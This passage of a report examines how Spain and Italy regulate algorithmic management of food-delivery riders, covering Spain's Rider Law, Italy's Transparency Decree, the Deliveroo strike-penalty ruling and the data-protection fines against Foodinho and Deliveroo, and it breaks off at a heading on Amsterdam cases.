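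Some facts support Glovo's position. A person quoted by the Catalan newspaper Ara recalled that riders had worked for years without fixed schedules and logged in when they wanted. If the Supreme Court had based its ruling only on the penalty for missing a booked hour, a platform could have escaped the ruling by abolishing booked hours. The judge pointed to other forms of control, noting that riders have to use Glovo's app, which determines how they deliver and at what price, and that Glovo's algorithm monitors their work. The judge also noted that Glovo gained by neither paying a wage for the hours worked nor contributing to the riders' social security.

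### What employment changed for riders

Glovo finished moving its riders to employment in July 2025. For the first time, employees did most platform delivery work in Spain, and Glovo's riders elected a works council. As employees, the riders gained the rights that the judge said Glovo had withheld, including a wage, limits on working time, rest breaks, holidays and social security.

The law left the software in place. Ara reported during the first month that Glovo had sent its staff a new policy on delays. The company would set an "average time per service" and adjust it by area, order volume and vehicle type. Riders could report an accident, bad weather or a problem at the restaurant through the app. Otherwise, Glovo would monitor their performance and discipline them if necessary. Riders had already begun to dispute some of the sanctions.

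Before the switch to employment, a slow or unavailable courier might have received fewer orders without any explanation. An employee who receives a sanction knows about it and can challenge it before a labour court. But riders who valued logging in whenever they liked lost much of that freedom, which was the platforms' main argument for self-employment. The freedom may have been real for some riders, but the law makes employment the default for all of them because legislators thought it was often an illusion.

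Complaints against Glovo continued. On 22 July 2025 a union branch at the company accused it of "systematic mistreatment and unacceptable conditions" before the Madrid inspectorate, according to Ara's *Glovo delivery workers in Madrid file a complaint against the company* (2025). In September 2026 the Catalan inspectorate opened proceedings against Glovo and its subcontractors for continuing deliveries during a heatwave, according to Europa Press' *La Inspección de Trabajo de Cataluña abre un expediente sancionador a Glovo* (2026). More complaints do not necessarily mean worse treatment, because an inspectorate has more rules to apply to an employer than to a company that buys services from self-employed couriers. The heatwave case would have been harder to bring under the self-employed model. Uber Eats also uses subcontractors.

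Evidence on pay is weaker than evidence on employment status. Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on working conditions, assessed seven platforms in its first report on Spain, which gives scores for 2024. Glovo received none of the ten possible points because it had not supplied enough evidence to earn any, so its score does not measure its actual conditions. The researchers concluded that many of the 2.6% of working-age people who rely mainly on platform work face low pay and dangerous conditions, and described the Rider Law as innovative but limited. The scores predate Glovo's switch, so they cannot show how the switch affected riders' income.

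### What a works council can find out

Glovo's works council can also use the right to information in Article 64.4.d. Riders had no works council while they were self-employed, so most could not benefit from this right until the presumption of employment made them employees. Employees in other industries did not have to wait for a change in status.

The article covers the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms and AI systems that affect decisions about working conditions, hiring or whether people keep their jobs. The labour ministry asked five experts to explain what this means in practice. Their guide, *Información algorítmica en el ámbito laboral* (Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues, 2022), defines variables as the facts a program uses and parameters as the weight of each fact in the result. Rules and instructions are the steps that lead from those facts to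 a decision.

Their example is a simplified delivery app. It excludes riders who are more than a kilometre from the restaurant or already delivering an order. It then scores the others, giving equal weight to how close they are and how many busy hours they worked in the past two weeks. The app offers the order to the rider with the highest score and, if that rider refuses, to the next highest. The experts don't specify a scoring scale, so the figures below are invented to show the effect.

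| Rider | Distance | Score for closeness (0–10) | Busy hours in two weeks | Score for busy hours (0–10) | Average | Place in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 m | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Second |
| B | 700 m | 3 | 18 | 9 | 6 | First |
| C | 1.2 km | – | 20 | 10 | – | Excluded |

Rider A is much closer to the restaurant but loses the order to B, who worked more busy hours. A works council that knew these rules could tell riders that the app rewards working evenings and weekends, even if their contract lets them choose their hours. It could also ask whether the weighting puts parents at a disadvantage. The experts think the company must tell the council how its algorithms affect equality between women and men.

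The guide lists 15 items a company should disclose, including the name and supplier of the software, the amount of human involvement, the data used to train the system, its error rates when it sorts people into profiles, and any audit the company has done. The company must give this information before it uses the system and again whenever the variables or parameters change. It must explain the variables and parameters in language that people without technical training understand, so a technical manual is not enough.

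The experts also compare Article 64.4.d with the GDPR, whose rules on automated decisions apply only where no person is meaningfully involved. If a program picks the ten best applicants and rejects the rest, those rules cover the rejected applicants, even if a person interviews the other ten. The works council's right also covers software that only supports a manager's decision.

In the experts' reading, the article does not require a company to hand over source code, imposes no general duty to negotiate the algorithm with the council, and usually does not require an audit. The company must still consult the council before it introduces such a system, and must negotiate if it uses an algorithm to choose whom to dismiss in a collective redundancy. Companies without workers' representatives have no obligations under Article 64.4.d, though the GDPR still applies to them.

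The law professor Beltran de Heredia Ruiz, in *Nadie da duros a cuatro pesetas*, welcomes the article but finds its scope hard to define. Read literally, it could cover a formula in an Excel spreadsheet. He expected employers to refuse some requests, leaving the courts to set the limits, although he would prefer collective agreements to set them. He also disagrees with the ministry's experts about audits. He thinks an audit may be the only way to comply if nobody at a company can explain a "black box" system.

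### Trade secrets

Legislators tried to settle the question of secrecy by writing in the preamble that information about how algorithms affect workers does not call companies' trade secrets into question. That position is easier to defend for a rider's place in the queue than for the exact weights in a delivery app's algorithm, which could help a competitor. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz points out that many employers also buy their software. They may not know how it works, and the supplier may have its own legal protection. He argues that the law makes employers responsible for finding out what they are buying.

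The problem is even greater for riders who work for a subcontractor. Their works council can ask the subcontractor for the rules, but the platform wrote them, and a subcontractor that receives only a list of orders may have little to disclose.

Gualda (2026), CCOO's head of legal studies, thinks that two rulings from 2025 have narrowed the scope for secrecy, as he explains in *Transparencia algorítmica y control democrático del poder tecnológico en la empresa*. In the first, about an automated credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that people must get an explanation that they can understand and use to challenge the decision. If the company invokes a trade secret, an authority or a court has to weigh the interests. Gualda infers that an employer cannot decide by itself how much to withhold from a works council. He argues that the employer must at least provide a working explanation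 of the system until an independent body has ruled.

The other ruling came from Spain's Supreme Court, which in September 2025 granted access to the source code of BOSCO, a government program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. Gualda would apply the same reasoning to companies, letting a council examine a system's code or an equivalent when documents are not enough to check how the system reaches its decisions, perhaps in a controlled setting or under a confidentiality agreement.

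His argument from the EU judgment is the stronger of the two, because the GDPR binds private employers directly. The BOSCO case rested on the public's constitutional right to information held by the government, and private companies have no corresponding duty to disclose. Gualda applies that ruling to companies "by analogy". He has a good answer to the fear of leaks, since the Workers' Statute already binds council members to confidentiality. But neither judgment concerned an employer that had refused a request under Article 64.4.d, and Gualda speaks for a union federation that would gain from a broad reading.

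### What the right to information has produced

The best-known result is the agreement that Just Eat signed with CCOO and UGT on 17 December 2021. According to the ministry's experts, its Article 68 guarantees human supervision of algorithms and forbids the use of data that could lead to discrimination, such as sex and nationality. Workers' representatives can also ask the company to send the person who supervises the algorithm to answer their questions.

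The agreement goes further than the law. Because the council may question a person, it can ask why a rider's orders fell last month, which a written description of the rules would not explain. The ban on certain data is a substantive rule. However, the unions did not obtain a say over the weights in the scoring formula, and the agreement does not show how often representatives have used their rights under it. Just Eat had decided to employ its riders, so it was probably more willing to bargain than other platforms.

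Some riders asked Just Eat and Glovo for their data themselves, as part of a research project, and both companies provided only limited information.

Glovo's new delivery times could be a good test of Article 64.4.d. Glovo uses an average time that varies with area, volume and vehicle to decide whom to discipline, which makes that time a parameter in the ordinary sense of the word. If the ministry's experts are right, the works council should be told how Glovo calculates it and, in advance, of each change to the method. Riders who know the method could contest a sanction by showing, for example, that Glovo had set the time for a motorbike when they were riding a bicycle.

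Gualda suggests that employees could also use the right when they challenge a dismissal or a change of shifts, by arguing that an employer cannot justify a decision if it cannot explain the software behind it. An employer that withheld this information could then lose the lawsuit, which may be a stronger incentive to disclose it than any fine.

### One inspectorate, two very different duties

Spain's general law on labour offences treats a breach of workers' information rights as a serious offence, but the fine is small, at between €751 and €7,500 under the scale set in 2021. The maximum is slightly less than Glovo was fined per rider in 2022. A company with thousands of employees could find it cheaper to risk the fine than to document its software, especially if the documents might help employees win lawsuits.

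The two clauses also give inspectors different starting points. To decide whether riders are employees, an inspector can interview them and find out who sets the price of a delivery, and one finding can cover thousands of people in the same position. The state has a financial interest in the result, because each reclassified rider brings in social security contributions. Under Article 64.4.d, someone first has to know that a company uses an algorithm. A works council then has to ask for the information, judge whether the answer is complete and complain if it is not. A successful complaint brings the state a modest fine at most.

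Official numbers are therefore more informative about the presumption of employment than about Article 64.4.d. The number of falsely self-employed workers whom inspectors move into employment gives some indication of the presumption's effect, but a low number of fines under Article 64.4.d could mean either that companies comply or that works councils never ask for the information.

Both clauses worked slowly and needed others to enforce them. The presumption of employment took inspectors, social security officials and prosecutors, and even then the largest platform held out for more than three years. Article 64.4.d has mostly depended on unions with the time and expertise to use it. The government now plans to change this article and extend the presumption to other platforms. According to Qué!'s *La reforma de la Ley Rider que obligará a auditar los algoritmos* (2026), the reform would require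 all companies to disclose and audit algorithms that affect workers. Companies would then have to act without a request from the works council, but with a maximum fine of €7,500, many might still wait until someone asks.

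## What did Italy's disclosure rules change?

While Spain was turning riders into employees, Italy left most of them self-employed and relied more on requiring companies to explain their software. Its Transparency Decree of 2022 obliged employers to describe automated systems to workers and unions, and unions won several lawsuits against delivery platforms under it. In 2023 an amendment limited the duty to "fully" automated systems, so an employer can claim exemption if a person takes part in the decision. The clearest changes in how platforms treat riders have come from outside the decree, mainly from discrimination law and pressure from prosecutors.

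### How Deliveroo's ranking penalised strikers

In December 2019 three unions in CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued Deliveroo in Bologna over how riders booked work. Every Monday Deliveroo opened a calendar of sessions for the following week, but riders got access at different times. Their access time depended on two scores, according to the Bologna court's order of 31 December 2020 (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021). A rider's reliability score fell if they booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. The participation score measured how often they made themselves available between 8 and 10 pm from Friday to Sunday, when people order the most food.

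| Calendar opens on Monday | Riders admitted | Hours a rider could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The 15% with the best scores | Up to 40 |
| 15:00 | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | The remaining 60% | One or two, sometimes none |

The estimates of hours come from Antonio Prisco, a rider who had been in all three groups and testified for the unions. Deliveroo's witness gave no estimate but agreed that early access meant more choice.

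Suppose two riders in the 11:00 group each miss a Saturday evening session, one because he overslept and the other because she was on strike. Both riders' reliability and participation scores fall, and both may drop to a later group, where fewer sessions are left to book. The striker can therefore lose future work as well as her pay for the evening. A union official told the court that this made riders reluctant to strike. Prisco's reliability once fell from 86% to 81% after he cancelled weekend sessions at short notice, which moved him from the 15:00 group to the 17:00 group. He estimated that this would cut his bookable hours from at least 13 a week to one or two.

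Deliveroo argued that riders could avoid the penalty, such as by logging in and refusing every order. But the app let them log in only inside the zone they had booked. The judge, Chiara Zompì, pointed out that a striker would have to turn up for work to strike, and a sick rider would have to leave home. Riders could also cancel in advance, but this would give Deliveroo time to replace the strikers. Deliveroo denied that late cancellations did any harm, although its website warned that cancelling less than 24 hours ahead could lower a rider's scores. The company never told the court exactly how it calculated the scores. Zompì held this against Deliveroo because it was best placed to explain the formula.

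Deliveroo also said that its system had no information about why a rider was absent and was not meant to have any. Zompì based her ruling on this point. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people in a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian courts treat union activity as a protected belief. A 2019 law had extended the ban on discrimination to self-employed riders, so Zompì did not have to decide whether the riders were employees. A rule that ignores reasons treats a striker the same as a rider who overslept, even though the law protects only the striker. Zompì applied the same reasoning to riders who miss a session because of illness, disability or a sick child.

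Deliveroo had weakened its defence by making two exceptions. If an accident kept a rider from working consecutive shifts, or if the site crashed, the company could run a program that simulated the missed session and preserved the rider's scores. Because Deliveroo could correct the scores, Zompì concluded that it had deliberately chosen not to do so for strikes and illness.

The ruling did not change the booking system, because Deliveroo had stopped using the scores eight weeks earlier, on 2 November 2020. The lawsuit may have influenced that decision, though Deliveroo admitted no fault. Zompì ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 in damages and to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. An appeal court ruled on the case in December 2023. *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a handbook from NIdiL CGIL, CGIL's union for non-standard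 workers, lists that ruling under algorithmic discrimination.

In November 2023 a court in Palermo found that Glovo's algorithm for distributing work discriminated on several grounds at once, but it rejected a complaint about the company's facial recognition (De Petris, 2024). De Petris argues that transparency rights are central to enforcing the law against this kind of discrimination. The Bologna case illustrates this, because the unions had to piece together Deliveroo's rules from web pages, a standard contract and witnesses.

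### What the Transparency Decree required

Legislative Decree 104 of 2022, known as the Transparency Decree, put the EU's 2019 directive on transparent working conditions into Italian law. It also added a duty on automated systems, Article 1-bis, which went beyond what EU law required, according to *Le ultime modifiche in materia di obblighi informativi nel rapporto di lavoro* (2023). The original article covered systems that provide relevant information for hiring, managing or dismissing people, assigning their tasks, or monitoring and rating their work. An employer had to explain:

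- which parts of the job the system affected, and for what purpose;
- its logic and how it worked;
- the categories of data and the main parameters behind it, including how it rated performance;
- how people checked and corrected automated decisions, and who was responsible for quality;
- how accurate and secure it was, and whether its measures could discriminate.

A notice like this from Deliveroo should have told riders about the two scores and the 15-minute limit. The last item would also have required the company to consider whether the scores disadvantaged strikers or sick riders.

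Employers had to give the same information to workplace union representatives or, where there were none, to local branches of the main unions. The duty also applied to companies that use certain self-employed workers, so Italian riders, unlike Spanish ones, could benefit from it while still self-employed. The fines are small, between €100 and €5,000 for each month of a breach, depending on how many workers it affects.

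Employers had reason to complain that the article was vague. *Obblighi informativi in materia di algoritmo e condotta antisindacale*, a commentary in the labour-law bulletin Bollettino ADAPT, notes that legislators had not precisely defined the decision-making and monitoring systems the article covered. Read broadly, the article might have required a company to write a notice about ordinary office software.

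### The effect of the word "fully"

The government changed the article in May 2023, less than nine months after it took effect, and parliament confirmed the change in July. The duty now applies only to "fully automated" decision-making or monitoring systems, and not to those protected by trade secrets.

Suppose a warehouse uses software to rank temporary staff by speed, and a supervisor looks at the ranking before deciding whose contract to renew. Under the 2022 wording, the employer had to tell staff about the ranking because it informed the decision. Since 2023, the employer can argue that the supervisor decides, so the system is not fully automated and staff need not be told about it. Even if the supervisor always renews the fastest workers' contracts, staff who don't know about the ranking are unlikely to ask how much it counts. This is close to null compliance, because the employer judges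 for itself whether it is exempt.

A court could still disagree with the employer, but only if someone brings a case. The GDPR still applies to the data. The exemption could be very wide, since the European Parliament's research service found that most current systems assist managers rather than replace them.

Labour lawyers criticised the amendment. *El deber de informar y el derecho a negociar* (Coterillo Laso, 2024) calls it a new setback for workers' rights. *Condizioni di lavoro trasparenti, prevedibili e giustiziabili* (Recchia, 2023) asks whether it undid what the 2022 article had achieved.

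### What unions won in Palermo and Turin

Italian unions went to court themselves rather than wait for the labour inspectorate. Since 1970 they have been able to ask a labour judge to stop anti-union conduct, through a procedure meant to be quick. They argued that an employer obstructs their work by withholding information the law entitles them to.

CGIL's unions in Palermo filed the first of these cases against Uber Eats on 19 January 2023. They asked the Tribunale di Palermo to order the company to hand over the information on automated systems that the Transparency Decree required. According to the Tribunale di Palermo (2023), they also accused Uber Eats of refusing to recognise a safety representative elected by the riders and of withholding its workplace risk assessment. The judge ruled in early April that refusing to provide the information on automated systems was anti-union conduct.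 Recchia considers the ruling important because under it the right to information belongs to unions as well as to individual workers, which makes the right a tool of collective protection. But riders had little time to benefit, because Uber Eats left Italy that summer.

The Palermo court's next ruling, against Glovo, came on 20 June 2023, about seven weeks after the government had narrowed the duty. The court found that even under the new wording Glovo had to inform the main unions, except about information covered by the exception for secrets (Sgroi 2023, *Rivendicazioni sindacali e nuovi diritti*). The word "fully" in that wording did not exempt Glovo, though a delivery platform is probably the hardest kind of employer to exempt, because software offers orders to riders within seconds, usually without a dispatcher. Glovo challenged the decision, and the Palermo court did not confirm it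 until 15 December 2025, according to NIdiL CGIL.

In Turin, unions asked for €10,000 for damage to their role and image, plus €500 for each day that Glovo delayed. Glovo replied that it had sent them its notice on algorithmic transparency on 19 May 2023, before the July hearing (Tribunale di Torino, 2023). The court still ruled against Glovo in August, which suggests that employers cannot always end such a case by sending a notice after the union has gone to court.

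These rulings gave unions access to information but did not oblige the platforms to change their software. A union that learns how an algorithm distributes work could use that information in a discrimination case or in pay talks. Riders had in theory been entitled to algorithmic transparency since 2022, but Collettiva's *Dossier Rider 2025* (2025), which reports a survey of riders by NIdiL CGIL, still listed it among the benefits the union expected from the EU's Platform Work Directive.

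There is even less evidence from other workplaces. The well-known lawsuits all concern delivery platforms, and there appears to be no public count of the labour inspectorate's inspections or fines under the decree. Banks, warehouses and call centres may be sending careful notices, or they may have decided in 2023 that they no longer had to send any.

### The AI law refers back to the decree

In September 2025, Italy's parliament passed a general law on artificial intelligence, Law 132. Article 11 requires that AI used at work improve working conditions, be safe, reliable and transparent, and not violate human dignity or discriminate against workers.

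The article also obliges employers to tell workers when they use AI, but only in the cases and manner that the Transparency Decree specifies. Read literally, this keeps the 2023 limit. The warehouse employer could use an AI model to rank its staff and still argue that it need not notify them because a supervisor makes the decision. The ban on discrimination applies whether or not a person is involved, but workers will find it hard to invoke against a system they haven't been told about.

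### Prosecutors and the 2026 rules on riders

In 2026 prosecutors in Milan pressed the platforms over pay and employment status, which disclosure rules do not cover. According to reports from August, which Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026) lists as background, Deliveroo made a first agreement with the prosecutors that included changes to pay and safety. In the same reports, the prosecutors said that Glovo's pay increases existed only on paper and that the company should hire its riders. In September a court in Turin ruled that Glovo must also pay riders for time spent waiting for an order.

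The government had meanwhile issued a decree-law against "digital gangmastering" on 30 April. The term comes from an old Italian word for middlemen who supply exploited labour, especially on farms, and extends it to apps. The decree-law introduced a presumption of employment for delivery riders and some rules on algorithmic transparency, but it did not transpose the whole Directive, according to Eurofound's *Italian Decree-Law No. 62 of 30 April 2026 on Fair Wages* (2026).

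UIL (2026), one of the three large union confederations, welcomed the presumption as protection against false self-employment and exploitation through algorithms, but warned that gaps elsewhere could weaken the decree. CGIL (2026) told parliament that the platform rules were partial and inadequate, saying they did not properly shift the burden of proof or set out duties of information, and left out intermediaries. *Dl lavoro favorisce contratti pirata e precarietà* objects that, in the final version, the governing majority limited the rules to food delivery and reduced the penalties for false accounts.

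### What the transposition adds

Legislative Decree 208 of 2026, which transposes the Directive, has been in force since 2 December and deals with several of CGIL's complaints. It extends the presumption of employment to all kinds of platform workers, counts control through automated systems as evidence, and puts the burden of proof on the platform. For people who already had a contract, the presumption covers only the period since 2 December, as NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme, subordinazione fino a prova contraria* (2026) explains. This limits claims for past wages and contributions like those Glovo faces in Spain. In the July draft, the limit did not apply to the separate presumption for delivery riders.

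The main changes to disclosure are in that draft, the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026). It requires platforms to explain decisions that automated systems "take or support", even when a person makes the final decision. For platforms, this reverses the narrowing of 2023. But the draft keeps the words "fully automated" in the general article on employers, so a courier would be entitled to know about a ranking that merely assists a manager, while a warehouse worker with the same kind of ranking might not be.

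The draft also gave workers and unions means of using the information:

- Riders could demand a written explanation of a decision within 15 days, and a reasoned reply to a request for review within 14.
- Platforms had to assess the effects of their systems at least every two years, together with workers' representatives.
- Representatives could bring in an expert to examine a new system, at the platform's expense if it had more than 250 workers in Italy.
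- Platforms had to report how many people worked for them and, where asked, their average hours and income.

Unions could use the last of these to check whether riders earn more once they become employees, which notices about software cannot tell them.

The final decree makes a deactivation void if no human made the decision. According to Sky TG24, it has one exception that was not in the July draft, which lets platforms block accounts automatically for up to 72 hours for security reasons, such as preventing fraud. Platforms may use this exception often, since suspected fraud was one of the reasons behind the Uber deactivations that the Dutch authority punished. Losing three days of work is a considerable loss for a courier who lives on daily earnings. Another late addition designates collective bargaining as the main way to settle pay, conditions and rights over algorithms, according to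 NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme digitali regolate dalla contrattazione collettiva* (2026).

Fines for violations run from €3,000 to €10,000, and can reach €60,000 if a violation affects at least 50 workers and concerns a matter such as pay or dismissal. The July draft set a separate fine of €500 to €1,500 for each person a platform fails to inform, so a platform that failed to inform 1,000 riders could owe up to €1.5 million. But the draft also applied Italy's general rule that when a single omission causes many breaches, the authority imposes one fine and may at most triple it. If that rule prevails over the fine per person, the same platform would owe no more than €4,500. Inspectors would also have to let platforms correct a breach where possible, so a company could wait for an inspection before writing its notice.

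The labour inspectorate enforces most of these duties. The data-protection authority, which had already fined Foodinho and Deliveroo over their handling of riders' data, keeps its own powers. Under the July draft, the inspectorate and the other authorities had to do the new work with their existing staff and budgets.

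## What have data-protection authorities and privacy suits achieved?

Italy's data-protection authority inspected Foodinho in July 2019, three years before the Transparency Decree. It used the GDPR, which protects anyone whose personal data a company handles and so covers riders whom Italian law treats as self-employed. Authorities and courts in the Netherlands and France have since applied the GDPR in cases about drivers and warehouse workers. These cases have revealed far more about how the software works than most notices to workers have, but companies have often kept using the disputed systems for years.

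### The GDPR rules that apply to software managers

The GDPR says little about work as such, so authorities mostly rely on its general rules.

| Article | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Use personal data lawfully and fairly, and keep no more than it needs | Delete old maps of riders' routes |
| 13 and 15 | Tell people how it uses their data, and give them a copy on request | Explain a rider's score |
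| 22 | Limit decisions that software makes alone, and provide safeguards | Let a blocked rider reach a person who can lift the block |
| 35 | Assess the risks before starting high-risk processing | Test a ranking for discrimination before using it |
| 88 | Follow any national rules on employees' data | Agree on monitoring tools with a union, in Italy |

Article 22 limits solely automated decisions and was the basis for the largest Dutch fine on Uber. It allows such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let people reach a human, give their side and contest the result. An app may therefore be able to rank or block riders by software if it offers these safeguards.

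Whether a person took part in a decision also affects how much a worker can learn about it. Where Article 22 applies, the company must give the worker meaningful information about the logic of the decision as well as the data. This gives companies a second reason to argue that a person was involved.

Article 88 also lets the Italian authority enforce a 1970 labour law. Under that law, an employer needs an agreement with a union, or permission from the labour inspectorate, before installing equipment that could monitor workers remotely.

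### What inspectors found at Foodinho in 2019

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data-protection authority, published its findings on Foodinho in *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021). Its inspectors spent two days at the company, directly examined its systems and spoke by phone to the legal office of its Spanish parent.

Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence score", and riders with higher scores saw the calendar of available shifts earlier. Work in high-demand hours made up 35% of the score and "productivity" another 35%. Productivity depended partly on checking in on time and accepting orders within 30 seconds. Customers' ratings counted for 15%, the number of deliveries for 10% and ratings from restaurants and shops for 5%. Ratings could lower the score but not raise it.

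Foodinho argued that its decisions were not automated because people had chosen these parameters. The authority disagreed, because choosing a formula in advance does not involve a person in each decision made with it. It accepted that the contract with riders made automated decisions necessary. But it found that Foodinho had failed to provide the required safeguards, since riders had no evident way to have a person review the results.

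The app also recorded a rider's position every 15 seconds during deliveries, and the company kept a map of each route for ten months. Foodinho had never assessed the impact of these practices on riders. It later sent the authority a preliminary risk assessment with only "N/A" in the section on measures to reduce risk. In its newer privacy notice, the company told riders that it made no automated decisions and created no profiles.

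In June 2021 the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million, about €139 for each of its 18,684 registered riders. It gave the company 60 days to correct its notices, carry out an impact assessment and let riders contest automated decisions, and up to 150 days to check its algorithms for errors and discrimination. The order did not require Foodinho to stop using the score.

### How a court cancelled the fine and another restored it

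A court in Milan annulled the order in April 2022 (Resta, 2023, *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*). The fine was 7.29% of Foodinho's turnover, and the judge thought the GDPR set a limit of 4%. The judge also concluded that a court could cancel the fine but not reduce it.

Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, rejected both arguments in September 2023. The GDPR caps fines for the most serious breaches at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Foodinho's turnover was about €36 million, judging by the Milan court's percentage, so the Milan court's reading would have limited the fine to about €1.4 million. The Court of Cassation also held that judges may lower a fine instead of cancelling it. It sent the case back to Milan, but Foodinho did not pursue it there, and the 2021 order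 became final.

The appeal makes it harder to say whether Foodinho disobeyed the order. The order's deadlines had passed before it was annulled, but it was not in force when inspectors returned in December 2022, although the GDPR applied throughout.

### Blocked accounts and a message to a dead rider

The inspectors returned because Sebastian Galassi was killed in a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while delivering for Foodinho. Two days later, the company sent a message to his account saying it had deactivated the account because he had not complied with its terms and conditions.

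Foodinho told the authority that an employee had closed the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the message was a human error. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) rejects that explanation. The system sent the same text whenever an account's status changed, whatever the reason. Other riders received it too, and it did not tell them they could ask the company to reopen their accounts.

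Inspectors visited three times between December 2022 and July 2023 and examined the databases behind the app. In 2022, Foodinho blocked accounts 53,861 times and deactivated 6,369 accounts. About 36,500 riders delivered at least one order that year, and some may have been blocked more than once.

The system blocked riders automatically, for example when they held too much cash from customers, had an expired document or reached an income limit of €5,000. An employee became involved only when the rider sent in the missing document or paid in the cash. For deactivations, the company emailed the rider, suspended the account and allowed six days for a reply.

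Foodinho had also changed the excellence score, which now used four measures covering the previous 28 days, with weights that differed between cities. In Florence, the number of deliveries counted for 45%, customers' ratings for 33%, work in high-demand hours for 17% and missed shifts for 5%. There were only six high-demand hours a week, usually at dinner time on Saturday and Sunday. A Florence rider who never worked them could lose up to 0.85 points out of five.

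The software then stretched each city's scores to fill the range from 0 to 5. If the lowest score in a city was 4 and the highest was 5, they became 0 and 5, and a rider with 4.2 dropped to 1.

Foodinho said riders could choose their shifts freely. The authority checked this against the company's own figures, which showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day. Riders with low scores could not book those shifts and so lost work.

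### Refusing orders, location data and facial recognition

Since 2019 Italian law has banned platforms from excluding riders or giving them less work because they refuse orders. Foodinho assured the authority that it never deactivated accounts for this reason. But its records listed "reassignments", meaning orders that riders refused or gave back, among the reasons for disconnecting riders. According to its training slides, riders who gave back all their orders in a shift lost their guaranteed place in it. Because these penalties broke labour law, the authority ruled that the related use of data was also unlawful under the GDPR.

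The inspectors also found that the software gave every Italian rider a "rating" of 4.5. Foodinho had been unaware of it and its staff did not know what it meant, so no rider could have asked about it. The rating was left over from an older version of the app, and the company removed it in January 2024.

The app sent riders' email addresses and phone numbers to Braze, an outside company that handled messages to riders, and sent identification numbers to the data firm mParticle and Google's Firebase service. Until August 2023 the app also tracked riders when they were disconnected or had closed it, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*.

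Foodinho used facial recognition to stop people from renting out their accounts, a practice that middlemen use to exploit riders. The authority found that no Italian law allowed the company to use biometric data for this purpose. Foodinho had switched the system off for about seven months because faults could have blocked riders unfairly, which suggested that the company could operate without it. Riders could also easily defeat the system by taking the selfie and then handing over the phone.

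### The argument that a person was involved

Foodinho defended itself with an expert report on the human work behind its decisions. The authority's detailed rebuttal is probably the best example of what a technical inspection can do that a written complaint cannot.

The experts had found 198 manual changes in a week. These were corrections to scores and shifts, not decisions about which score to give, and they were very few for a system that rated many thousands of riders. The experts had also argued that there were few enough deactivations for staff to review each one. But they counted 3,768 between March and late December 2022, the inspectors' figures for the whole year gave a daily rate almost 40% higher, and staff also had to deal with the blocked accounts.

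The most serious flaw was in the database query that the experts used to select deactivations. It returned only records containing an employee's email address, so it could not have found any deactivation made by the system alone.

The authority also examined why Foodinho deactivated riders. One reason was booking several shifts in less than a second, which the company took as proof that a rider was using a bot. An employee reviewing such a case has little to decide. European guidelines require reviewers to have the authority and competence to change a decision, and Foodinho had no evidence that its reviewers' checks made a difference.

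In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this defence harder in a case about credit scores. It held that an automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a manager who nearly always follows a ranking. It helps less when a manager uses the score as one factor among several, and outsiders can seldom tell which of the two is happening.

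### What had changed between the two orders

| | 2019 inspection | 2022–2023 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Score for booking shifts | Five measures, no adequate way to contest it | Four measures, still no adequate way to contest it |
| Impact assessment | None | Facial recognition only; scoring and location added in February 2024 |
| Storage of route maps | 10 months | Up to 10 years |
| Access to riders' data in other countries | Open to ordinary staff | Still possible until February 2024 |
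| Privacy notice | Left out the scoring | Still denied making automated decisions |

Some practices had become worse. Foodinho was storing maps for longer than before, saying that ten months had been too short for tax purposes and requests from public authorities. During the first case, it had said it was limiting staff to data from their own area, but in 2023 inspectors logged in with an Italian manager's account and could still see riders abroad.

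Other changes followed the investigations closely. Foodinho adopted a notice about automated systems in May 2023, during the unions' lawsuits, but at least 7,405 riders had already started work without it. In early 2024, after the authority had sent its accusations, Foodinho restricted access to data in other countries, widened its impact assessment and removed "bad rating" as a possible reason for deactivation. Its new standard messages were still drafts when the authority issued its second order in November.

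Besides imposing the €5 million fine, the authority ordered the company to stop using facial recognition and to stop sharing riders' location data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Data Protection Authority ruling in investigation into Foodinho for privacy violations*. It also ordered the company to prevent discrimination through customer feedback and to comply with the law on remote monitoring, according to Eurofound; it had given both orders before, in 2021. Foodinho argued that the case copied the earlier one and that nobody should be punished twice for the same conduct. The authority replied that the new case covered a later period and practices such as facial recognition, which the company had not used in 2019.

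Even the second order did not ban the excellence score. The Palermo court had gone further in its 2023 discrimination ruling, condemning three of the four measures (all except customers' ratings) and ordering Foodinho to draw up a plan to remove the effects.

### Deliveroo in Italy

On 22 July 2021, six weeks after the first Foodinho order, the authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021). The case concerned about 8,000 riders, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The fine was therefore roughly €310 per rider, more than twice the rate for Foodinho.

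Deliveroo recorded its riders' location every 12 seconds and kept the data for six months, according to the law firm Willkie (2021). It also timed each stage of their work to the minute, including the gap between a delivery and the next order. According to another law firm, A&O Shearman, the authority found that Deliveroo had not clearly explained how its algorithms assigned orders and shifts, and ordered it to check their accuracy regularly. By the time of the fine, Deliveroo had already stopped using the ranking that the Bologna court condemned, though the investigation may have contributed to that decision.

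### Uber and Ola drivers go to court in Amsterdam

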